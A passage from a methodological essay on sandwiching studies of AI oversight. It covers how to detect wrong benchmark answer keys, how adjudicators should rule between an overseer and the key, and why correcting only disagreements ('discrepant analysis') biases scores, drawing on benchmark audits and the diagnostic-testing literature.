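- Every reader with unlimited time considered the question answerable and unambiguous.
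- Those readers' average rating of how much of the story the question required was at least 1.5.
- The question writer's answer matched the one that the readers had voted for.

The researchers then reviewed each question and its two answer options before the human experiments. Michael and colleagues also used only questions for which every reader with unlimited time chose the keyed answer. Of these questions, 59% had three such readers and the rest had five. The debaters still rated the keyed answer as wrong or probably wrong 3% of the time. A few readers can share a misreading, or guess which answer the writer intended.

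Both groups deliberately chose questions that hurried readers tended to get wrong. Without the other checks, this would have raised the share of wrong keys, because correct answers count as mistakes when the key is wrong, which makes the question look hard. Researchers who choose difficult questions for a sandwiching study should therefore expect more wrong keys than in the full benchmark, unless they also check that careful readers agree with the key.

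All three studies also reduced multiple-choice questions to two options, which can hide a wrong key. Kenton and colleagues generally paired the keyed answer with another option chosen at random. If the key to a four-option question is wrong and the true answer is among the other three, the random choice has only a one in three chance of picking it. Otherwise, the judge must choose between two wrong answers and can't rightly reject the key. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues instead used the option readers had considered the most tempting wrong answer. If the key was wrong, that option might well be the true answer, so this method makes a rightful rejection more likely.

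### Two detection pipelines

Researchers who audit benchmarks have combined several of these signals systematically. Nahum and colleagues used GPT-4, PaLM 2 and small versions of Mistral and Llama 3, with four prompts each. Each of the 16 combinations assigned probabilities to the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent". They averaged the probabilities for each label, took the label with the higher average as the ensemble's answer, and used that average as its confidence.

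Two of the researchers then relabelled every example on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label. They worked separately, without seeing either label. They agreed on 76% of the examples at first and on 93% after discussion. The table covers 160 examples from each dataset.

| Dataset and task | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong | Share of disagreements confirmed |
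|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC, fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Slightly under half of the disagreements were errors in the original labels, and the share was over two-thirds when the ensemble was more than 95% confident. A high threshold therefore saves expert time, but it misses the wrong labels that the experts found where the ensemble was less confident. The experts checked only disagreements, so nobody knows what share of all the errors the procedure caught.

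In the MedCalc-Bench audit by Ye and colleagues, physicians made the final check. Each question gives a patient note and asks for a medical score, such as one that helps doctors decide whether to admit a patient. To make the answer key, GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts calculated the answers. Because experts didn't write the key, the audit is an example of how to find errors but doesn't show how often experts make them.

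Ye and colleagues first ran an inexpensive audit to see whether a larger effort was worthwhile. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each of the 1,047 test answers and the working behind it. At least four copies flagged each of 279 answers (26.6%). A physician selected seven of these in his own field and agreed with the models each time.

The researchers next had five copies of the same model recalculate every score without seeing the original answer. The copies could search the web, run calculations and reply that a score could not be determined from the note. A new answer generally required the same result in at least four of the five runs, although the researchers accepted some near-agreements. Of the 887 questions that received new answers, 220 had one that differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 had a score that the model judged could not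 be determined. Together, these two groups make up 27.3% of the test set.

The two stages produced similar error rates, but this is limited reassurance because both used the same model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a vote among copies of the model would not catch a scoring rule that every copy misinterpreted. The researchers also set aside 160 questions on which the copies failed to agree. They suspect that errors are more common among these, so a list of confident disagreements may leave out some of the worst questions.

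Finally, three physicians reviewed 50 questions on which the original and recalculated answers differed most. Each question went to one physician, who usually saw neither answer. The recalculated answer matched the physician's in 37 cases and the original in 10. These figures don't apply to the whole test set, because the researchers chose severe disagreements. The recalculated answer didn't match in 13 cases, so replacing the key with the model's answers would have introduced new errors.

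Some of the errors came from faults that could affect many questions. One script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures a patient's level of consciousness, counted the same feature twice, so any answer calculated with it could be too high, even if no model or physician had objected to that answer. When the physicians' answers exposed a systematic mistake in the recalculated scores, Ye and colleagues also corrected the other questions about the same score. Researchers who find one wrong key in a sandwiching study could likewise check the other questions from the same practice test or author.

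## How to decide whether the overseer or the key is right

Researchers can settle each suspicious question by having an expert work on it herself before she compares the key with the overseer's answer, and by not telling her where either answer came from. This is slower than showing her both answers at the start and asking which is right, but an expert who knows that one answer came from a colleague and the other from a layperson with a chatbot will probably lean towards the colleague's. The parts of this procedure come from benchmark audits and annotation studies, not from sandwiching.

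### The checks in order

Unless the study is multiple-choice, it is worth checking that the two answers really differ before consulting an expert. In one physics question about a rope, the key gave the tension as √6*P*/18 and GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, gave it as *P*/(3√6). The automatic marker gave the model no credit, although the two expressions are equal. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit 250 questions from four benchmarks that the model had apparently failed, and 95 of these failures were marking errors like this one.

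An adjudicator then reads the question with no answers attached and decides whether its wording allows only one answer. Ansari and colleagues also had their auditors examine the question, along with the key, before judging the model. They counted a missing assumption as a fault only if the answer depended on it and a reader could not infer it from the question. One question, about the lowest energy of a model of a magnet, did not specify which of two standard conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Some ambiguities become apparent only after someone has answered under the other reading, so the adjudicator should repeat this check at the end.

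The physics audit's labelling scheme is also less useful for a sandwiching study. The audit gave each case a single label, with one category for both wrong keys and ambiguous questions, so when the key was wrong, the label did not record whether the model was right. This did little harm in the audit, which aimed to count the model's genuine failures. A sandwiching study needs to record both whether the key was right and whether the overseer was right, because an overseer can reject a wrong key and still give a wrong answer.

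Next, at least two fresh experts answer the question separately, without seeing the key, the overseer's answer or the model she used, so that they have no earlier answer to defend and aren't swayed by anyone else's. Ansari and colleagues had to work this way on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, because they didn't have its official solutions. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) chose a similar method for checking pairs of machine-learning experiment plans, one from a published paper and the other edited to contain a flaw. Human validators picked the plan they thought sounder before learning which was which, then judged whether the pair was valid. They were more likely to judge a pair valid when their blind choice had matched the key, and the study estimates that 86% of all its pairs are valid.

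Blind answers settle many easy cases, but experts working alone miss things on hard questions. The adjudicators therefore see both answers with the evidence for each, labelled only A and B and in random order to hide their origin. An answer copied from a chatbot is often recognisable by its style, so someone outside the panel should rewrite both cases as short lists of claims and sources. When the key is only a letter, that person also has to write the best case for it, or the overseer's answer will win because it is the only one with an argument.

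Evidence can mislead adjudicators as well as inform them. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied how people label factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts judged a passage, read comments on it from earlier annotators and a language model, and then revised their judgement. Some experts who had seen no error reported one after reading the comments. The comments may have pointed out real mistakes, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling comment can be incorrect. Researchers who record each verdict before and after the adjudicator sees the evidence can at least measure how often the evidence changed the verdict.

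When a language model adjudicates, researchers should also show it the answers in both orders and treat the case as unresolved if its verdict changes. Ebadian and colleagues tested models this way on pairs of plans. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound plan in about 66% of presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Models also tended to prefer flawed plans that looked more specific or conventional.

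Adjudicators need five possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Key wrong | The question has one correct answer, and the overseer gave it but the key doesn't |
| Overseer wrong | The key gives the correct answer and the overseer didn't |
| Both wrong | The question has one correct answer and neither gives it |
| Ambiguous | The wording allows both answers |
| Unresolved | The evidence or the available expertise is not enough to decide |

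An overseer whose answer fits no reading of an ambiguous question is still wrong. Adjudicators can mark a case "unresolved" because, without that option, they will usually accept the answer key when in doubt, and researchers will then count the doubtful cases as the overseer's mistakes.

The adjudicators should also receive some questions on which the overseer and the key agreed. If they see only disputes, they will learn to expect an error each time.

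### Mistake or ambiguity

The verdicts "key wrong" and "ambiguous" are easy to confuse, because in both cases the overseer has a good argument against the key. A reviewer can separate them by imagining how the key's author would respond to that argument. The key is wrong if she would have to withdraw her answer, and the question is ambiguous if she could defend her answer under another reading of it. The question's wording must allow that reading, even if it is the one she had in mind.

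In *DeepFact* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues rechecked labels in Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims that people had marked true or false. Several of their cases show how the test works. In one, the key lists as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. No sensible reading of the claim makes that label correct, so the key is wrong.

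The key also marked as true the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. The Japanese company Lawson dates from 1975, but the brand began with an American dairy shop in 1939. Huang and colleagues relabelled the claim as false. The claim is ambiguous by the test above, because the key's author could reply that "Lawson" means the Japanese company.

A case from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, is harder. The key labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The paired abstract reports no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but carriers of one rare mutation had an odds ratio of 2.26 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 5.15), and other research has linked such mutations to the disease. The key's author could defend the claim if it covered only common variants, but it mentions the gene without qualification,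 so she would probably have to withdraw the label. Someone who reads scientific shorthand more generously might disagree. It helps if adjudicators write down the reading that would make the key correct, so that someone else can check whether the claim's wording allows it.

New evidence can also change which answer is correct. SciFact marks as true that medication for attention deficit disorder does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. That agreed with a large study from 2011, but newer work with longer follow-up reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Researchers should choose a date and judge the key by the evidence available then, or an answer that was right when it was written can look like the key author's mistake.

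*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of this test with real annotators. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, false, or neither. They could choose more than one label, and gave a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

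In one pair, the first sentence was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the second sentence as false because the first gave the price in cents. On review, that annotator rejected this reason, presumably because a lowest price doesn't limit the highest. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would have kept a label that the first annotator had withdrawn.

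Across the full set, the annotators did not endorse 11% of their own reasons. Removing these raised agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance) from 0.35 to 0.50. Some apparent differences of opinion were therefore mistakes. But an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, so many of the differences were probably real.

Authors can also be too lenient with themselves. For the label "neither", the author or the colleagues rejected 153 reasons, and in 92 of those cases only the colleagues objected. An adjudicator should therefore ask whether the author could defend her answer under the wording, and give less weight to whether she does defend it.

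### Experts who concede after seeing the key

GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions published in 2023, shows that measured agreement with a key can rise once reviewers have seen it. Experts answered questions that others in their field had written, and on the complete set these validators matched the key 65% of the time. They then saw the keyed answer and commented on the question. The dataset's creators found that in about a quarter of the mismatches, the validator had admitted or described a mistake in the comments. Counting those cases as agreement raised the figure to 74%.

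It was reasonable not to treat every mismatch as a flaw in the question, because an expert who can name the step where she went wrong has probably gone wrong there. The remaining 26% of questions may have wrong keys, ambiguous wording, or validators who made mistakes without saying so.

But only the validators' first answers were blind. When they conceded, they knew which answer was the author's, and nobody had prepared an equally good case for the other answer. An expert who has struggled with a question and then reads a confident solution may give in too easily. The creators also knew the key when they decided which comments counted as concessions. Authors could revise their questions after the first validator's comments, but nobody asked them to choose between two unlabelled answers.

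A validator can concede to the key without mentioning a fault in the question, as happened with one question in quantum computing. The first validator called their own answer a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out that the question's wording was wrong, because it described a quantum state in a way that applies only to operations on states. The keyed answer may still have been the best of the options.

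Concessions matter most for GPQA Diamond, the subset that researchers use most. It includes questions that both validators answered correctly and questions that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. A validator who was right but conceded could therefore help a wrong key get in. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts review Diamond and marked seven questions as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt. The new experts weren't blind either, because they were reviewing worked solutions based on the question writers' explanations. If anything, having just read the case for the key makes their objections more credible.

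### Audit-then-Score

DeepFact provides the most detailed evidence on experts who reconsider their own answers. Huang and colleagues wanted to check long research reports written by AI systems, which can contain hundreds of factual claims. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area. The students wrote research questions, three AI systems produced reports on them, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test used 15 reports, so there were probably only about five experts.

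To measure the experts' accuracy, Huang and colleagues hid 143 known-answer items among the 621 claims. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a sentence from a report, such as swapping the papers credited with two different findings or calling one of several factors the primary one. The other 23 were narrow claims that a model and then a person had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

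Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the known-answer items, despite reporting high confidence. Huang and colleagues then used a protocol they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI agent checks every claim. Where its verdict differs from the current key, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
2. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons for the current answer, and changes the key only if the agent's case is stronger.
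3. The researchers score the agent against the revised key, and the next agent starts from there.

The experts audited three agents, each stronger than the last. Accuracy on the known-answer items rose to 80.4%, then to about 85%, then to 90.9%.

Huang and colleagues also recorded who was right at each stage. The shares below reproduce the scores before and after the first audit, so they appear to cover only that round.

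| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share of known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The agent was right and the expert wrong on 40 items, and the expert accepted the correction on 32 of them. The expert was right and the agent wrong on 23 items, and the agent misled the expert on 4 of those. So the experts were fairly good at telling good challenges from bad ones. After the audit, they were more accurate than the agent, which was right on about 73% of the items.

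They still had 28 items wrong at that point. The agent had also been wrong on 16 of those, and the audit corrected none of them.

### How much auditing is enough

Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded audits as if the experts had checked only a random share of the disagreements and left the rest of the key unchanged. Auditing a quarter of the disagreements in each round gave 66.4% after the first round and 76.2% after the third. Auditing half gave 72.0% and 85.3%, and auditing three quarters gave 73.4% and 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from auditing all of them.

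A team that plans several rounds of adjudication can skip some disagreements in each round and lose little. But most sandwiching studies will adjudicate once, if at all, and in a single round even going from three quarters of the disagreements to all of them added 7 points.

Experts first labelled all 621 claims, then audited 361, 247 and 182 of them in three rounds. Together the audits took 34.5% of the experts' time, less than the original labelling.

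Huang and colleagues also let the agents audit one another. A weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, and they conclude that the available evidence limits the result more than the auditor's skill does. If the same is true of human adjudicators, a sandwiching study with a fixed budget should spend more on assembling the evidence for each answer and less on recruiting eminent judges.

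### Why 90.9% is probably too flattering

An auditor who marked every known-answer item as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 contained planted errors. Among the ordinary claims, only 27% were unsupported. Experts who became more suspicious from one round to the next would therefore have improved on the test while rejecting more true claims elsewhere. Only the 23 items without planted errors could have revealed this, and the overall score doesn't show how the experts did on them. This matters for sandwiching studies because the same suspicion would make an adjudicator too ready to side with the challenger.

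The same experts also saw the same claims up to four times, so some of the improvement may come from having another look. No group rechecked its answers unaided, so we can't tell how much. The experts knew which verdict was their own, which may be why they stuck to a wrong answer on 8 of the 40 items where the agent was right. New adjudicators who don't know where either answer came from might do better on those items, but they might do worse on others because they would know the reports less well.

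About a month later, the experts reviewed the ordinary claims again with access to all the agents' verdicts, and gave the same answer 92.7% of the time. This shows that their judgements were stable but is not evidence that they were correct.

Huang and colleagues then tested their strongest agent design on three existing datasets and had people review its disagreements with the keys. These reviews are closer to what a sandwiching study needs, because the errors in the keys occurred naturally.

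On SciFact, the agent disagreed with the key on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 cases, the reviewers found that the dataset's own evidence didn't support its label. For the other 17, experts compared the two sides' evidence without knowing which was which. They preferred the agent's case in 4 and the dataset's in 6, and could not decide the other 7. Huang and colleagues applied the agent's 40% share of the decided cases to all 17, counted the agent as right on all 12 unsupported labels, and estimated its accuracy at 94.7%, up from the original 84.6%.

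That estimate is generous, because a label can be true even if its evidence is poor, and the undecided cases may differ from the decided ones. If only the four blind verdicts count in the agent's favour, its accuracy is 86.7%. The true accuracy is probably between the two figures, and the width of that range is a good reason to report unresolved cases separately.

On ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions with answers from language models, the agent disagreed with the key on 90 of 200 sampled sentences. Huang and colleagues set aside 14 that made no checkable claim, and experts relabelled 30 of the other 76 without seeing the agent's verdict or the key's. The experts agreed with the agent on 28 of the 30, but they were allowed to use language models, so their verdicts may not have been independent of the agent's.

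For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers who had built the agent reviewed the disagreements. They attributed 32 of 36 to label noise, which includes ambiguous and subjective claims. They also report that the agent's accuracy rose from 82% to 93% after the audit, but crediting the agent with all 32 cases would give 98%. A rise to 93% corresponds to 22 cases. They don't explain the difference, though perhaps they left out claims that had no right answer.

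### When the adjudicators make mistakes

Adjudicators who are usually right can still make many bad changes to a key, because most challenges to it are wrong. In the invented study of 1,000 questions described earlier, an assisted overseer disagrees with the key 148 times and is right 48 times. Suppose adjudicators accept 90% of the right challenges and 10% of the wrong ones. They then accept about 43 right challenges and 10 wrong ones, so only about 81% of their changes are correct.

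The key still improves a good deal. It had 60 errors to begin with. The adjudicators remove 43 of them and introduce about 9 new ones, which leaves roughly 26. (The tenth wrong challenge they accept probably replaces a sound key too, but in 6 of the 100 wrong challenges both the overseer and the key are wrong, and accepting one of those just swaps one error for another.)

The same adjudicators would accomplish almost nothing if the key had fewer errors. The right-hand column assumes that 1.42% of the key's answers are wrong, as estimated for MMLU, and keeps everything else the same.

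| Invented example, 1,000 questions | 6% of keys wrong | 1.42% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the key | 148 | 111 |
| Overseer right | 48 | 11 |
| Right challenges that adjudicators accept | 43 | 10 |
| Wrong challenges that they accept | 10 | 10 |
| Share of accepted changes that are correct | 81% | 51% |
| Wrong keys before adjudication | 60 | 14 |
| Wrong keys afterwards | 26 | 14 |

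Half of the changes to the better key would be mistakes, so it would end up with about as many errors as before, but on different questions. The more carefully a key has been vetted, the stronger the evidence adjudicators should need to overturn it.

Requiring two adjudicators to agree helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. They would then accept 81% of the right challenges and 1% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the changes to the worse key and 90% of those to the better one would be correct. In practice their mistakes will overlap, since they read the same evidence and often had the same training. Huang and colleagues tried requiring both a human and an AI auditor to accept a change. Accuracy on the known-answer items rose from 86% to 88% in the second round but fell slightly in the third, from 90.9% to 90.2%, because the stricter rule also blocked good corrections.

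The assumed rates of 90% and 10% may be optimistic. In the first DeepFact audit, the experts accepted 80% of the right challenges and 17% of the wrong ones. Because most of the challenges were right, 32 of the 36 changes the experts accepted were correct. At the same acceptance rates, only about 69% of the changes in the invented study with 6% wrong keys would be correct.

Disagreement between adjudicators is another clue to how often they err. When Cecil and Freedman had two people judge the same disputed passage, the pair disagreed on 19% of passages if they were medical experts and 33% if they were professional fact-checkers. If each adjudicator errs equally often and independently of the other, those figures imply error rates of about 11% and 20%. But agreement can hide errors, since two adjudicators who accepted every challenge would never disagree, even when the challenges were wrong.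 Both medical experts reported a mistake in 90 of the 114 passages and neither did in only 2, so they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

Known-answer items are therefore the only direct way to measure how often adjudicators err. Researchers need some that pair a wrong key with a correct challenge and others that pair a sound key with a persuasive but false challenge. They also need many items, because a small sample leaves the error rate uncertain. If adjudicators accept 3 of 30 false challenges, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of accepting them runs from about 2% to 27%. In the first invented study, the share of correct changes could then be anywhere from 62% to 95%.

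## How to rescore the overseers once the key is in doubt

Once adjudicators have ruled on the suspicious questions, researchers can keep the original key, drop the disputed questions, correct the key and rescore everyone, or report results under both keys. They could also correct the key only where an overseer challenged it, but this usually inflates the overseers' scores.

### What each rule does to the result

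Suppose experts recheck all 1,000 questions in the invented study described earlier, make no mistakes, and so find all 60 wrong keys.

| Rule | Assisted | Unassisted | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original key | 85.2% | 57.9% | 27.3 points |
| Drop the 60 wrongly keyed questions | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| Correct the 60 keys and rescore everyone | 89.4% | 59.1% | 30.3 points |

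Keeping the original key makes scores comparable with earlier work, and it may be the best choice when the key is very accurate and the adjudicators are less so. Researchers who keep it can still estimate how far off the scores might be. If an audit finds that a share *e* of the key's answers is wrong, true accuracy is within *e* of measured accuracy. Gema and colleagues estimated this share at 1.42% for MMLU. At that rate, a measured accuracy of 78% means a true accuracy between 76.6% and 79.4%, provided the study's own sample of questions is typical.

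Dropping the wrongly keyed questions gives nearly the right estimate of the benefit here, but it also removes the 48 questions on which an assisted overseer rightly rejected the key, so the study can no longer measure how often that happens. The remaining questions may also be easier than the original set. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a medical test look better than it is in actual use.

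Who decides that a question is disputed matters a great deal. If researchers dropped every question on which the assisted overseer disagreed with the key, she would score 100%.

Correcting the key removes marks as well as adding them. With all 60 keys corrected, assisted overseers gain 48 marks and lose 6, while unassisted overseers gain 27 and lose 15. If researchers instead used an appeals procedure, giving a mark to each overseer who wins her dispute, all 21 undeserved marks would remain. The score of the experts who wrote the key also has to drop from 100% to 94%.

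Reporting both sets of scores takes little extra work once the corrected key exists, and it shows readers how much the results depend on the correction. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, recommends this for image-recognition benchmarks after an audit of several. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to recognise, 32% of the images taken from the older ImageNet collection had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet rescoring the best model on these images against the relabelled classes changed its accuracy by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.2), and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. A very poor key can therefore give a total close to the corrected one, because marks gained on some items can offset marks lost on others, though nobody could have known before the rescoring that this would happen here.

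Ambiguous and unresolved questions need a separate rule because correcting the key can't settle them. For medical tests that sometimes return an unclear result, the FDA advises against discarding those results and suggests, as one option, calculating performance twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. In a sandwiching study, researchers could similarly score ambiguous questions twice, first crediting every defensible answer and then only the keyed one. They could score unresolved questions first by the key and then by the challenger's answer. If the benefit of assistance is similar each time, the doubtful questions have little effect on it.

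### The bias of rechecking only disagreements

Rechecking all 1,000 questions is expensive, so researchers may use disagreement-only correction, in which experts recheck only the 148 questions where an assisted overseer disagreed with the key. Suppose again that the experts make no mistakes. They find that the overseer was right on 48 of the 148, which raises her score from 852 to 900, or 90.0%.

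The overseer's true accuracy is 89.4%. The difference comes from the 6 questions on which she and the key gave the same wrong answer. Nobody disagreed with the key on those questions, so nobody rechecked them, and she still gets credit for them.

The 0.6-point error grows as overseers repeat more of the key's mistakes. Suppose another overseer is just as accurate on the 940 correctly keyed questions, but on the 60 wrongly keyed ones she gives the true answer 40% of the time and the key's wrong answer 50% of the time.

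| Invented example | Independent overseer | Deferential overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer where the key is wrong (*r*) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Repeats the key's wrong answer (*s*) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score under the original key | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Score after disagreement-only correction | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| True accuracy | 89.4% | 87.0% |

The corrected scores are identical, although one overseer is 2.4 points more accurate than the other. The correction raised the deferential overseer's score from 0.6 points too high to 3 points too high.

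In general, correcting the key only where overseers disagree with it overstates their true accuracy by *es*, while the original key misstates it by *e*(*r* − *s*). The correction therefore makes the estimate less accurate whenever *s* is more than half of *r*. Researchers can check that condition only by rechecking some of the answers where the overseers agree with the key.

None of the sandwiching studies described so far reports *s*, and estimates of it from AI benchmarks vary widely. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which score the answers of other models. One agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had flagged as mistaken, compared with 38% for its peers.

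RVL-CDIP, a set of scanned documents for testing document classifiers, is an even more extreme case. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet one model matches 98.8% of the labels. If the test set has the average share of errors, that model must repeat nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy can't exceed 90.7%. Experts who rechecked only its disagreements with the labels would look at 1.2% of the documents and could only raise its score.

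### Discrepant analysis and its critics

Researchers in diagnostic testing call disagreement-only correction "discrepant analysis" or "discrepant resolution". It became popular as a way to evaluate DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. Laboratories had relied on growing the bacterium in culture, which misses some infections. When the new test was positive and the culture negative, the patient might well be infected, so researchers ran further tests on those specimens, reclassified the patients whose infections they confirmed, and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

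Alula Hadgu's *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996), published in *The Lancet*, pointed out that discrepant analysis produces estimates that are too high even when a perfect test resolves every discrepancy. Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* (1999) also objects on principle that a new test should have no part in determining the truth against which researchers score it. In discrepant analysis it does, because its results determine which patients are tested again.

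Not everyone thought the bias was serious. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) examined it under conditions suited to evaluating a chlamydia test against culture, and Hadgu's 1999 paper responded to claims that discrepant analysis estimates specificity (the share of uninfected people whom a test clears) with less bias than culture does. The arithmetic above shows that each side can be right in some cases, since correcting only the disagreements brings the independent overseer's score closer to the truth than the original key did but makes the deferential overseer's score worse. Discrepant analysis had drawn criticism in several leading journals by the time Hadgu's editorial *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* appeared in 2000.

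The FDA sided with the critics. In its worked example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A trustworthy third test shows that the new test was right in 8 of the 9 disagreements. If researchers revise the older test's results in those 8 cases, apparent agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 people on whom they agreed, so the new test was right about 212 people, or 96.4%, which is closer to the original figure than to the revised one.

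Correcting the key only where overseers disagree with it can never lower agreement, since a disagreement can become an agreement but not the reverse. If a coin flip decided the 9 disagreements in the new test, apparent agreement would still rise to about 98% on average. A rise in agreement after this kind of correction is therefore no evidence that the correction was sound.

Two 2026 evaluations of respiratory infection tests show that practice still varies. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test to recheck specimens with 86 discordant results. The third test agreed with the new test in 55 cases and the older one in 31, and the researchers reported these numbers without reclassifying any results. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* also retested discordant specimens, for four viruses,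 but then scored both tests against whichever result two of the three tests gave, so the new test's results helped determine the reference it was scored against.

Audits of AI benchmarks can have the same problem. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models flagged 363 of 4,917 labels that state which meaning a word has in a sentence, and human reviewers corrected 211 of them. Those corrections gained GPT-5.5 190 marks and lost it 5. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence that GPT-5.5 had not simply memorised the old labels. It is weaker evidence of how accurate GPT-5.5 is, because reviewers checked only the labels the models had flagged.

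### One rule for every condition

The bias gets worse if researchers review only one group's objections. In the table below, experts never make mistakes, and assisted and unassisted overseers repeat the key's errors independently of each other.

| Disagreements that experts recheck | Whom researchers rescore | Assisted | Unassisted | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted overseers' | Assisted only | 90.0% | 57.9% | 32.1 points |
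| Assisted overseers' | Everyone | 90.0% | 59.0% | 31.0 points |
| Each group's own | Each group on its own | 90.0% | 60.6% | 29.4 points |
| Either group's | Everyone | 89.6% | 59.3% | 30.3 points |

Only the last rule recovers the true benefit of 30.3 points, because a wrong answer in the key goes unchecked only if both groups also give it, which happens on one or two questions. But experts have to recheck about 490 of the 1,000 questions, and at that point they might as well recheck them all. The rule would also miss more errors if the two groups tended to repeat the same ones.

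The model's own answers have to go through the same rescoring. Suppose the assisted overseers copied the model's answers to all 1,000 questions, so their supervision added nothing. If experts reviewed the overseers' challenges to the key but not the model's identical ones, the overseers would score 90.0% and the model 85.2%. The 4.8-point difference would look like a gain from human supervision, but it would come entirely from the scoring.

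A simple safeguard is to have adjudicators judge the answers rather than the people who gave them. For each question, they list the acceptable answers, and a script rescores every condition against that list.

Researchers should also write the rule down before they see any results. In this invented study, the measured benefit ranges from 27.3 to 32.1 points depending on the rule, so anyone who chose the rule afterwards could pick the number they liked, perhaps without realising it. The plan should specify the main analysis, which questions go to adjudication, how each verdict changes the scores, and how many agreements to audit. Otherwise researchers will be inclined to look harder for mistakes in the key when assistance seems to have failed.

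### Repairing the score with a random audit

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements. It asks for a trustworthy standard and a check of at least some of the agreements. Researchers can use the random sample of agreements they draw to find shared errors for this check too.

Take the deferential overseer, who matched the key on 876 questions, 30 of which were shared errors. A random sample of 200 of those matches would contain about 7 shared errors, or 3.5%. Applied to all 876, that makes about 31. Researchers subtract these from her corrected score of 900, which gives 869, or 86.9%. This is almost exactly her true accuracy of 87.0%. More generally,

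estimated true accuracy = *M*(1 − *k*/*n*) + *Dq*

where *M* is the share of questions on which she matched the key, *k* is the number of errors found among *n* audited matches, *D* is the share on which she disagreed with the key, and *q* is the share of those disagreements in which she was right.

The estimate is right on average, but any one sample will be somewhat off. With 200 audited matches, the 95% margin is about 2 points either way, compared with a bias of 3 points if researchers skip the audit. The independent overseer's score had little bias to remove. Her sample would probably contain one or two shared errors, giving an estimate of 89.6% or 89.1%, respectively.

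Even a low error rate among the agreements matters, because there are usually so many of them. In the item response theory audit, 81% of the flagged benchmark items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. If such an audit flagged 100 of 1,000 items, 81 of those would be faulty and so would 27 of the other 900, which means a quarter of the faulty items would go unflagged.

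If the adjudicators wrongly reject even 2% of sound agreements, they will report about 4 nonexistent errors in a sample of 200. For the independent overseer, this would lower the estimate by about 1.7 points, nearly three times the bias the audit was meant to remove. A second expert should therefore confirm every shared error before it counts.

Medical statisticians have not settled how well such audits work in practice. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference. They found that modified forms of discrepant analysis also retest a sample of the agreements, but concluded that more research is needed to show whether this removes the bias when the third test is itself imperfect. If the adjudicators are reliable, the truth is known for only part of the sample, a more familiar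 problem for which the review lists 51 statistical methods. Other methods need no trusted reference but rely on stronger assumptions.

### Fifty knee X-rays under two sets of labels

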